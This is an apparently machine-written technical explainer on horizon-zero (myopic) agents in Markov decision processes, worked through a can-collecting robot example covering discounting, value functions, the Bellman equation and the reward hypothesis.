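# Horizon-zero agents: maximising only immediate reward, and why future rewards matter

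## States, actions, rewards and returns

Many decisions come in series. A fishing fleet decides each season how much to catch, and this season's catch affects how many fish there will be next season. Each choice in such a series brings an immediate reward and also changes the situation in which the agent (whoever or whatever is choosing, such as a person, firm, robot or program) must choose next. A horizon-zero agent, also called "myopic", takes the action at every step that it expects to bring the largest immediate reward, and gives no weight to anything later.

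How much a horizon-zero agent loses depends on how strongly its present choices affect its later ones. Describing that effect exactly requires a model of repeated choice, and the standard one is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It came out of operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, stores and the like, in the 1950s, and is now the common framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from experience which actions bring it reward. An MDP has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, and a reward function.

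### A robot that collects cans

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's best-known textbook, explains these parts with a small example. A mobile robot with a rechargeable battery collects empty soda cans in an office. It periodically chooses whether to search for cans, stand still and wait for people to bring it some, or return to its base to recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot.

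The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, in effect give a test for this: the state and the chosen action should be enough to determine the rewards and the chances of what follows. The robot's state is its battery charge, which for simplicity has only two levels. We write s for a state and S for the set of all states, so S = {high, low}.

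An *action* is an option open to the agent, and A(s) is the set of actions available in state s. Here A(high) = {search, wait} and A(low) = {search, wait, recharge}. A(high) leaves out recharge because recharging a high battery would be pointless. Actions in an MDP can be as small as sending a voltage to a motor or as large as going to graduate school, and the steps can vary in length.

The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For any given s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 over all next states s′.

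The *reward* is the number the agent receives for a single step, written r(s, a, s′) when it also depends on the next state. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can. Sutton and Barto give numbers for only two rewards, −3 for a rescue and 0 for a recharge, and use letters for the other quantities. Suppose the robot collects an average of 3 cans per search and 1 per wait, and each search has a 50% chance of running the battery down, from high to low or from low to flat. The whole model then fits in seven lines.

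| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.5 | 3 |
| high | search | low | 0.5 | 3 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.5 | 3 |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 0.5 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

In the rescue line, the battery ends up high because the rescuers recharge it. The robot collects no cans on a step that ends this way, so its entire reward for the step is −3.

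Searching on a low battery therefore pays 3 or −3 depending on how it turns out, and the robot has to choose before it knows. What it can use is the average over the possible next states:

r(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · r(s, a, s′), summed over all s′.

For a search on a low battery, the average reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0. For every other choice, it is the number in the table. After this averaging, the reward function depends only on the current state and action. Murphy (2025) writes it this way from the start in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field.

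The robot does not set its own rewards. Sutton and Barto treat the calculation of reward as part of the agent's environment, even when it physically happens inside the machine. They do so because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could change it at will would have no task.

### What "Markov" requires

The probabilities in the table depend on the present battery level and the action, and on nothing earlier. A robot whose battery is low after one search faces the same chances as a robot whose battery is low after ten. This is the Markov property, which carries the name of the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. With Sₜ and Aₜ for the state and action at step t, and Rₜ₊₁ for the reward that follows, it reads:

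Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ, Aₜ).

On the left are the chances given the full history, on the right the chances given only the latest state and action.

Under this equation the past can still matter a great deal, provided that the state includes whatever is relevant from it. Sutton and Barto therefore treat the equation as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) use the example of a cannonball, whose further flight depends only on its present position and velocity, however it came by them. Position alone would not be enough, because two balls at the same height, one rising and one falling, will land in different places. If the state contained only position, the Markov property would fail, and adding velocity would restore it.

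The same fix works for the robot. Suppose its battery wore out with age, so a search on a low battery ended in a rescue half of the time in the first month and four times out of five after a year. "Low" would then no longer be a state in the required sense, but "low, after 400 charges" might be. Course slides from McGill University (2026) give the rule that anything the agent should have remembered counts as part of the state.

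Adding information to the state increases the number of states. A counter that runs from 0 to 999 turns the robot's two states into two thousand. If the state were the complete history, the Markov property would hold trivially, but no state would ever occur twice, so the agent could learn nothing from earlier visits.

According to Machado's lecture slides for a University of Alberta course, the property requires only that the state keep all useful information from the past, not that the agent know everything useful. The robot doesn't know where the cans are, but the model still holds as long as the robot's past would not help it guess. In some problems, the agent cannot observe the state itself and gets only noisy information about it. These need a harder model, the partially observable MDP. Everything below assumes that the agent can see which state it is in.

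### Policies

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. If the rule always picks the same action in state s, π(s) is that action. If it picks at random, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is "always wait". The robot has two options in one state and three in the other, so it has 2 × 3 = 6 policies that involve no randomness. The number of such policies grows quickly with the size of the problem. *Decision Processes*, a textbook treatment of MDPs, has an example in which a robot on a ten-by-ten grid has four possible moves in each square, which makes 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰.

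A policy can choose each action using only the current state. Bellman (1954) argued in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* that this is a practical way to carry out a long series of decisions, because nobody needs the full list in advance, only a rule for what to do in whatever state turns up. Puterman and Chan also allow rules that use earlier states and actions. But they note that in problems without a fixed end, under several of the usual ways of scoring a policy, some rule that uses only the current state and stays the same at every step does as well as any rule that uses this history.

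### Adding up rewards

A reward belongs to one step. To compare whole courses of action, the agent has to combine the rewards of many steps into one number, and that number is the *return*: the sum of rewards from now on, possibly discounted. Without discounting, and with T as the last step,

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T.

Adding up the rewards works well for a game or any other task that ends, but not for a robot that runs indefinitely. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 100, so the agent cannot use the sum to decide which is better. It could use the average reward per step instead, but then early rewards would not count. *Decision Processes* illustrates this with a reward of a million on the first step followed by 1 forever, which has the same average as 0 followed by 1 forever.

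The more common way out is to shrink each reward according to how long the agent has to wait for it. The *discount factor*, γ, is the weight, from 0 to 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, this sum is finite even when it has infinitely many terms. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

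Here is one return worked out by hand. The robot starts with a high battery, makes the choices in the table below and stops after five steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Step | Battery | Action | Reward | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | search | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | low | recharge | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | high | search | 3 | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| 4 | low | search, then rescue | −3 | 0.729 | −2.187 |
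| 5 | high | search | 3 | 0.6561 | 1.9683 |

The undiscounted return is 3 + 0 + 3 − 3 + 3 = 6. The discounted return is the sum of the last column, about 5.21. With γ = 0.5, the weights on later rewards shrink much faster, and the return is about 3.56. With γ = 0, the return is just the first reward, 3.

A shorter way to calculate the return is to start from the last step. The return from any step equals that step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step, or Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The return from step 5 is 3. The return from step 4 is −3 + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3, from step 3 it is 3 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = 2.73, from step 2 it is 2.457, and from step 1 it is 5.21, as before. Later calculations use this method repeatedly.

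The meaning of γ depends on the problem. In economics, it can reflect an interest rate, since money now is worth more than the same amount next year. It can also be the probability that the agent is still running at the next step, so a robot with a one-in-ten risk of being scrapped after each step would use γ = 0.9.

A theorem about preferences over endless sequences of outcomes provides a deeper justification. It assumes that the first period matters to the agent, that the agent's preferences about the first two periods do not depend on what comes afterwards, and that the agent ranks two sequences with the same first outcome by the remainder alone. Together with some technical conditions, these assumptions hold exactly when the agent's preferences can be represented by a discounted sum of rewards, for some discount factor and reward function. *Decision Processes* calls them "quite strong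 assumptions". They exclude, for example, an agent who values two outcomes together more than the sum of their separate values.

### Value

The five-step run above was one of many that could have happened. The battery might have stayed high after the first search, or the robot might have escaped the rescue. *Value* is what remains after averaging over all such accidents: the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. In symbols,

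vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s] and qπ(s, a) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a],

where Eπ is the average over everything that could happen while the agent follows policy π. In qπ the agent takes action a first, whatever π prescribes, and follows π from then on.

The policy "always wait" is a simple example because its outcomes don't depend on chance. The robot gets 1 per step forever, so with γ = 0.9 both states have a value of 10. If it searches once on a high battery and then waits forever, it gets 3 now and a future worth 10 from the next step on, so the search has a value of 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Recharging a low battery and then waiting forever has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is less than the 10 from waiting straight away. Recharging is worth less here because a robot that only waits has no use for a full battery. It could be worth far more under a policy that included some searching.

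### From machine repair to mail order

The MDP originated in a problem about maintaining equipment. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Bellman (1957) considered a machine that produces items one after another. Any item may be defective, and the machine may break down, with probabilities that depend on the machine's age. The owner has to decide when to inspect the machine and when to replace parts. If trouble can start in k places, the state is a list of k numbers, each giving how many items the machine has produced since that place was last examined. This illustrates the Markov property, because a short list of numbers replaces a long history of wear and repair.

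Ronald Howard came to the same kind of model while writing a thesis, by studying which Sears, Roebuck mail-order customers should get a catalogue. He recalled (Howard, 2002) that the model had about 50 states and one transition each season, and that the reward was the profit from the transition less the cost of the catalogues. The work led him to a new method for finding the best policy. He published the method in 1960 with artificial examples because the Sears study was confidential.

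The best mailing policy balanced the expected immediate return from a mailing against its effect on the customer's later states. It differed from both the policy Sears had been using and the one that maximised expected immediate return. Howard's model predicted that the best policy would raise the profitability of the catalogue business by a few percent, worth several million dollars a year. When Sears applied the policy to all its customers, the results closely matched the prediction.

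## What a horizon of zero means

Like one of the mailing policies in Howard's study, a horizon-zero agent maximises the expected immediate reward. In state s it takes the action

π₀(s) = argmaxₐ r(s, a),

where argmaxₐ stands for the action a, out of those available in s, that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The expression here is the expected reward of the current step and nothing else. If two actions tie for first place, the agent may take either, so a problem can have more than one horizon-zero policy.

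Setting γ = 0 gives the same rule, because the return is then just the first reward. The value of an action, qπ(s, a), becomes r(s, a) for every policy π, because π affects only later rewards, which now have no weight. Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic" because it is "concerned only with maximizing immediate rewards". *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, a 2021 paper on setting rules for agents who may misreport what they know, also treats being myopic as equivalent to having a discount factor of 0.

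An agent can also have a horizon of zero without discounting. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, modelled a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and passes some of it to a trustee, the experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to give back. The model players look 0, 2 or 7 rounds ahead and weight every round in that range equally, so γ is 1 up to a cut-off. A player who looks 0 rounds ahead cares only about the current round but isn't necessarily selfish. Some model players dislike ending a round richer than their partner, and because this dislike is part of the immediate reward, they may give money back without considering the next round.

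### Zero or one

Authors number horizons in two ways. One is to count only the rounds after the present one, as Hula and colleagues do, which gives an agent that maximises only immediate reward a horizon of 0. *Lookahead Policies*, part of a textbook on decisions under uncertainty, uses the same method. Its agent plans the current decision and H later ones, so H = 0 leaves only the current decision.

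Texts on problems of fixed length mostly define the horizon as the number of rewards that matter, including the immediate one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who care equally about the next h rewards and not at all about anything later, so a person with h = 1 cares only about the immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a proposal for short-sighted training of AI systems, give the rule for π₀ an effective horizon of 1. The name "horizon-zero" refers instead to the number of future steps that matter, which is one less than the number of rewards.

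Discounted problems may have no last step, but a common rule of thumb gives them an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ). This is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals the number of undiscounted rewards with the same total weight. The sum includes the present reward, so an agent with γ = 0 again has a horizon of 1. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives this measure alongside another, the number of steps needed to use up half of the total weight, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ).

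| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps to half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |

The 0 in the last column is the formula's limit as γ falls to 0. In whole steps the answer is 1, because the first step must end before half of the weight is used up.

Both measures are only summaries, and a discounting agent still gives some weight to rewards beyond its effective horizon. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which the agent can take 10 now or go for a jackpot of 200 four steps later. With γ = 0.5 the effective horizon is 2, yet the agent goes for the jackpot, because its discounted value is 200 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5. If γ is below about 0.47, the agent takes the 10 instead. A horizon-zero agent takes the 10 however large the jackpot is.

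A horizon can also belong to the problem instead of the agent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) distinguishes the length of an episode from the fixed number of steps an agent looks ahead at each decision. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Wang, Du and colleagues use H for the length of an episode, so H = 1 describes a problem that lasts one step. Even a far-sighted agent maximises only the immediate reward in such a problem because there are no later rewards, whereas a horizon-zero agent does so even when the problem continues.

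### The robot that never recharges

For the can-collecting robot, applying the rule takes only a look at the expected rewards.

| Battery | Search | Wait | Recharge | Horizon-zero choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 3 | 1 | not available | search |
| low | 0 | 1 | 0 | wait |

The robot searches as long as its battery is high. Each search has a 50% chance of running the battery down, so this phase lasts two searches on average. Then the robot waits. Waiting leaves the battery low, so the robot faces the same choice at every later step and waits forever, collecting one can per step. If it recharged once, it would give up one can and could then search again at three cans per step. It doesn't recharge because it gives no weight to cans collected on later steps.

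π₀ depends only on r(s, a), so changing the transition probabilities while r(s, a) stays the same never changes which action the robot chooses in a given state. If every search on a high battery ran the battery down, instead of half of them, searching would still earn a reward of 3 and waiting a reward of 1, so the robot would still search. It would do the same if searching also permanently broke the charger. A far-sighted robot would have to reconsider its policy in both cases.

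The condition that r(s, a) stays the same matters because the expected reward for searching on a low battery depends on how likely the search is to end in a rescue. If the chance of a rescue is x, the expected reward for searching is 3(1 − x) − 3x = 3 − 6x, which is more than the 1 from waiting when x is below one third. A horizon-zero robot whose battery was good enough to bring x below one third would search on a low charge as well. The transition probabilities can influence its choice, but only through the reward of the current step.

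### Short horizons and steep discounts

People also use "myopic" for agents that give some weight to the future. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, apply it to an agent that discounts future reward heavily, and operations researchers apply it to policies that treat each period's choice as a separate problem. The Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, treats maximising only immediate reward as the most extreme form of myopia. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls agents that give no weight to later time "time-limited myopic" and counts them as one of several kinds of myopic agent.

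Even one step of foresight can change an agent's behaviour. With a horizon of 1, the robot adds the current reward and the next one without discounting. On a low battery, it recharges, because recharging and then searching brings 0 + 3 = 3, while waiting twice brings 1 + 1 = 2. Searching also totals 2 on average, because it brings an average of 0 immediately and leaves the battery high or low with equal probability, so the next step adds an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

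More foresight can sometimes make an agent do worse. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize grows the longer it waits: nothing at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3, and so on towards 1. An agent with a horizon of 1 always sees a slightly larger prize at the next step, so it keeps waiting and never gets anything. A horizon-zero agent that lets the first step pass claims the 1/2 at step 2, because claiming gives more immediate reward than waiting.

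Steep discounting works differently from a short horizon, and Chan and colleagues model the two separately. Suppose that the robot takes all future rewards into account, with some γ above 0. If it waits for ever on a low battery, its return is 1/(1 − γ). The alternative is to recharge whenever the battery is low and search whenever it is high. Write H and L for the values of a high and a low battery under this policy. Then H = 3 + γ(H + L)/2 and L = γH, which gives

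L = 3γ / ((1 − γ)(1 + γ/2)).

This is greater than 1/(1 − γ) when 3γ > 1 + γ/2, that is, when γ > 0.4. A robot with γ = 0.3 therefore waits on a low battery, as a horizon-zero robot does, while an undiscounted robot with a horizon of 1 recharges. In the jackpot example, the discounted agent is the more far-sighted one. With γ = 0.5 it goes for the 200, while an agent with a horizon of 1 takes the 10 because the 200 is beyond its horizon.

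Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, found a similar switch in a simulation. One action gave a reward of 4 immediately, and the other gave 1,000, but only after the agent had chosen it six times in a row. Agents with γ from 0.1 to 0.4 behaved exactly like a myopic agent, and agents with γ of 0.6 or more chose the delayed reward. At 0.5 the agent alternated between the two, probably because its approximate search couldn't reliably distinguish two close values.

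Even the agents at the low end of that range were not horizon-zero agents, because a large enough delayed reward would change their choices. With γ = 0.4, a reward of 10,000 six steps away is worth 0.4⁶ × 10,000, or about 41, while a reward of 4 at every step for ever is worth only 4/0.6, or about 6.7. The same is true for any positive γ and any finite delay, although the reward may need to be larger.

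An agent can also make the same choice as a horizon-zero agent because it looks far ahead. In another example from Samiei and colleagues, the agent can take a reward of 10 now, or follow a path with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 10, as a horizon-zero agent would, but because it foresees the loss at the end of the path. It is therefore hard to tell from a single choice how far ahead an agent looks.

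### Greedy agents and agents that do not predict

"Greedy" is a more treacherous word than "myopic". Farquhar and colleagues use it for an agent that maximises r(s, a). Samiei and colleagues use it for an agent that picks the action with the highest return, future rewards included. In reinforcement learning an agent is often greedy in this wider sense, with respect to a value function v:

argmaxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ], with the sum over all s′.

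The agent calculates only as far as the next state but still takes later rewards into account, because v(s′) already sums up everything that could follow from s′. If v gives the values under the best policy, the greedy action is the best action.

With γ = 0.9, the equations above give the robot's high-battery state a value of 20.69 and its low-battery state 18.62. On a low battery, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18.62 = 17.76, searching 17.69 and recharging 0.9 × 20.69 = 18.62. A robot that is greedy with respect to these values therefore recharges, while one that is greedy with respect to the immediate reward waits.

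An agent with a planning horizon of 0 can still care about the future. Woodford's *Finite Planning Horizons* (2018) models households that plan their spending for the current period and k more, then use a value function to judge the situation the plan leaves them in. With k = 0, a household plans only one period's spending but still cares how much money it has left afterwards, so it is not a horizon-zero agent in the sense used here.

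At the other extreme, some agents decide without considering the future. The "Planning Horizon" section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls these agents "non-planning" and distinguishes them from "greedy or myopic" agents, which look one time step ahead. A horizon-zero agent often needs to look that one step ahead. For example, the robot can't calculate the expected reward of searching on a low battery without the probability that the search will end in a rescue. It doesn't need to predict any further because it attaches no value to being in the next state.

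An agent could also learn the averages by trying each action many times and recording the rewards, without modelling where its actions lead. Or its designer could do the calculation and install a table that lists "search" for a high battery and "wait" for a low one. The robot would then behave just like a horizon-zero agent without predicting anything. If the table listed "recharge" for a low battery instead, the robot would behave like a far-sighted agent, still without predicting anything. A policy is horizon-zero if it maximises the immediate reward in every state, however the agent arrives at its actions.

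### How long is a step?

A step covers one decision, and Sutton and Barto note that it need not be a fixed interval of real time. For example, when the robot's agent chooses to search, other parts of the control system steer the robot around the office and work its arm, and the agent makes no new choice until the search period ends. Farquhar and colleagues define the end of a step as the point where the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could use in choosing its next action.

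One step may therefore contain a year-long project. Suppose a building firm can put up a house, which costs 5 a month for eleven months and brings in 155 in the twelfth, for a profit of 100. Or it can rent out its machines for 2 a month, or 24 a year. If a horizon-zero firm decides once a year, it compares 100 with 24 and builds. If it decides every month, it compares −5 with 2 and rents out the machines every time. The costs and payments are the same in both cases, and only the length of a step differs.

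A firm with a horizon of zero can accept eleven months of losses for a payment in the twelfth, because the payment arrives within the same one-year step. The firm still gives no weight to anything after that step. If building the house wore out the machines and left the firm with no income next year, it would build the house anyway.

The year counts as one step only if the firm commits to a schedule at the start. If it can look at the price of timber in April and decide whether to carry on, April begins a new step. A schedule fixed in advance can still be as elaborate as the firm likes. With two options in each month, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible schedules. Each is a single action, and finding the best one is planning in the ordinary sense. A horizon of zero therefore does not limit how far ahead an agent looks in clock time. Farquhar and colleagues, who want people to be able to judge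 an AI system's actions one step at a time, warn that very long or consequential steps are very hard to evaluate.

A horizon-zero agent also behaves oddly when steps differ in length. Suppose it can choose between a one-day job that pays 10, with the same offer again tomorrow, and a one-year job that pays 100. A year of daily jobs would pay 3,650, but the agent compares only 10 with 100 and takes the one-year job, whereas an impatient person would take the 10 today.

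## Why the reward function need not mention the future

When its battery is low, the can-collecting robot earns a reward of 0 for recharging. A horizon-zero robot waits instead, while a far-sighted robot recharges, although both have the same reward function. That function depends only on the current battery level and the action, so it can't be what makes the far-sighted robot take later steps into account.

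An agent's concern for future rewards comes from its objective. A reward function scores a single step, while an objective combines the scores of many steps into one number to maximise. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and neither does the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4. Rewards get their meaning from ranking one way of behaving above another, which requires someone to choose how to combine them. Two agents with the same reward function can therefore prefer different sequences because their objectives differ. An agent that maximises the undiscounted sum prefers 2, −1, 0, 4, which totals 5, to 3, 0, 0, 0, which totals 3. An agent that counts only the first reward prefers 3, 0, 0, 0.

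In chess, the reward can depend only on the result of the game. Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Almost every move then earns 0, so a horizon-zero player has no reason to prefer one move to another until a move could end the game. A player that maximises the sum of rewards has a reason to protect its king on move ten, because doing so changes its chance of a +1 on move forty. Sutton and Barto think the reward should specify only the goal, leaving the agent to work out how to reach it. They advise against extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as capturing pieces, since the player might then find a way to capture pieces but lose the game.

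### The Bellman equation

Averaging both sides of the rule for returns, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, gives the Bellman equation. For a policy π that always picks the same action in a given state, it takes three lines:

vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

= Eπ[Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s]

= r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) · vπ(s′), summed over all s′.

The first line is the definition of value, and the second splits off the first reward. The third uses the Markov property: once the agent is in s′, its expected return from there is vπ(s′), however it arrived. (If π picks actions at random, the right-hand side also needs an average over actions.)

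The term r(s, π(s)) carries the present. The term that begins with γ carries the entire future, compressed into one number for each possible next state. For the robot on a low battery with γ = 0.9, the two terms look like this, if it searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one from the next step on:

| Action now | Present term | Future term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 0 | 17.69 | 17.69 |
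| wait | 1 | 16.76 | 17.76 |
| recharge | 0 | 18.62 | 18.62 |

A horizon-zero robot considers only the immediate reward of an action, while a far-sighted robot also counts the rewards that follow. Searching and recharging have the same expected immediate reward, so they differ only in the state they lead to. Recharging always ends with a high battery, but searching does so only half the time.

The future term depends on the transition probabilities, which is why a far-sighted agent can change its behaviour when no reward has changed. Suppose the charger breaks, and recharging now leaves the battery low. The rewards stay the same, so the horizon-zero robot goes on waiting. For a robot with γ = 0.9, the best policy is now to search at every step, whatever the battery level. This gives the high state a value of 16.5 and the low state 13.5, and both numbers satisfy the Bellman equation:

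16.5 = 3 + 0.9 × (16.5 + 13.5)/2 and 13.5 = 0 + 0.9 × (16.5 + 13.5)/2.

Waiting forever is worth only 10. The robot searches on a low battery because half of those searches end in a rescue that recharges it. This plan follows from adding up rewards in a world where rescue has become the only way to get a full battery, and nothing in the reward function describes it.

Here the values came ready-made and needed only checking. Finding them, and the best policy along with them, is the business of planning methods.

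### Rewards that depend on the next state

The rewards in the robot's original table have the form r(s, a, s′), which still depends only on the current step. The next state, s′, hasn't happened yet when the robot chooses, but it is the outcome of that step, and as Sutton and Barto point out, the environment determines the reward and the next state together. A reward for arriving in a state therefore belongs to the step that ends there.

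Replacing r(s, a, s′) by its average, r(s, a), changes no policy's value. To see this, write the Bellman equation with the longer reward. Its right-hand side is an average over next states:

Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γvπ(s′)] = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · r(s, a, s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · vπ(s′).

The first sum on the right is r(s, a) by definition, so both kinds of reward give the same equation. For a given policy, this equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so both kinds of reward give the policy the same value.

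A search on a low battery is a good test, because the reward and the next state pull in opposite directions. The robot either collects 3 and ends up with a low battery, or gets −3 and ends up with a high one. Counting each case in full gives

0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 18.62) + 0.5 × (−3 + 0.9 × 20.69) = 9.88 + 7.81 = 17.69.

Adding the future term to the average reward of 0 gives 17.69 again. The link between the bad reward and the good state doesn't change this total, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated.

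The replacement preserves only the average reward. A search that yields 3 or −3 with equal probability has the same r(s, a) as one that always yields 0, so an owner who dislikes unpredictable results would need the longer form.

### Rewards that depend on the past

A reward may also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the office needs a step without a search to refill with cans. A search then brings 3 cans if the robot did not search on the previous step, but only 1.5 if it did. Waiting still brings 1. To keep the sums short, assume the battery never runs down.

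If we leave out the battery, the robot has only one state, and r(s, search) is no longer a single number. As with the ageing battery, we fix this by adding information to the state, which is now "fresh" if the robot did not search on the previous step and "picked over" if it did.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| fresh | search | picked over | 3 |
| fresh | wait | fresh | 1 |
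| picked over | search | picked over | 1.5 |
| picked over | wait | fresh | 1 |

Each reward now depends only on the present state and action.

Recording the past doesn't give the agent foresight. In the picked-over state, searching brings 1.5 cans and waiting brings 1, so a horizon-zero robot searches on every step and gets 1.5 cans each time after the first. A far-sighted robot has the same information but also gives weight to the office being fresh on the next step, so it alternates between waiting and searching, which brings 4 cans every two steps. With γ = 0.9, starting from the picked-over state, alternating is worth about 19.5 and constant searching is worth 15.

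A longer memory means more states. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes how to keep only what matters, by treating two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and leave the agent with the same preferences among all ways of continuing. This construction can still produce infinitely many states.

At the extreme, the state contains the complete history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that step-by-step rewards are then easy to construct for any agent that can give each history a utility, a number for how good the whole history is. The reward for a step is the change in utility over that step. If the utility goes from 0 to 2, stays there and then rises to 7, the rewards are 2, 0 and 5, which add up to 7. But an agent may be unable to calculate such rewards, because this generally takes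 a perfect memory of everything that has happened.

*Subjective functions* (2025) applies the same idea to goals, which seem to belong to the agent and not to its surroundings. The agent chooses its own goals as it goes along, so the same event can bring a reward one day and nothing the next. Adding the current goal to the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP again.

### The reward hypothesis

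The computer scientist Richard Sutton has proposed that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of such rewards, which are numbers the agent receives step by step. He calls this the *reward hypothesis*.

If a goal is just one particular policy, the hypothesis is easy to prove, because the designer can give +1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*). Most goals also include a ranking of the ways of falling short and a ranking of gambles, such as a small but certain gain against a large but doubtful one.

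Bowling and colleagues therefore start from an agent's preferences among gambles over finite histories, and look for the exact conditions under which rewards can express those preferences. Four of their conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their theory of rational choice under risk. Completeness requires that, given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third gamble C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. An agent meets all four conditions exactly when it ranks gambles by their expected utility, for some utility function u.

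None of these axioms is about time. The fifth one is, and Bowling and colleagues call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The difference in utility between them must then shrink by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that may depend on t but not on A or B:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

where t·A is the history that begins with t and continues with A. If γ(t) is 1, the step makes no difference to how strongly the agent prefers A to B.

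A reward function follows almost at once. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A).

This has the same two parts as the Bellman equation, a number for the present step and a weight on everything after it. The converse also holds, so rewards for single steps can express an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have written out the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

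*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the hypothesis "axiomatically settled". The theorem settles which goals qualify, and some plausible ones do not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that completeness rules out values that can't be compared, as some philosophers think is true of happiness and justice. A larger state doesn't help, because describing two outcomes in more detail doesn't supply the missing comparison.

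Limits on risk conflict with independence. Suppose the robot's owner wants as many cans as possible but accepts at most a 10% chance of a rescue. Plan A brings 5 cans with a 10% chance of a rescue, and plan B brings 8 cans with a 20% chance, so the owner must choose A. If a coin toss instead decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays at its base, where it collects and risks nothing, plan A brings 2.5 cans on average with a 5% chance of a rescue, and plan B brings 4 cans with a 10% chance. Both plans are now acceptable, and the owner prefers B. Enlarging the state cannot fix this, because the limit applies to the chances over all possible runs, and a state can only record what has happened in one of them.

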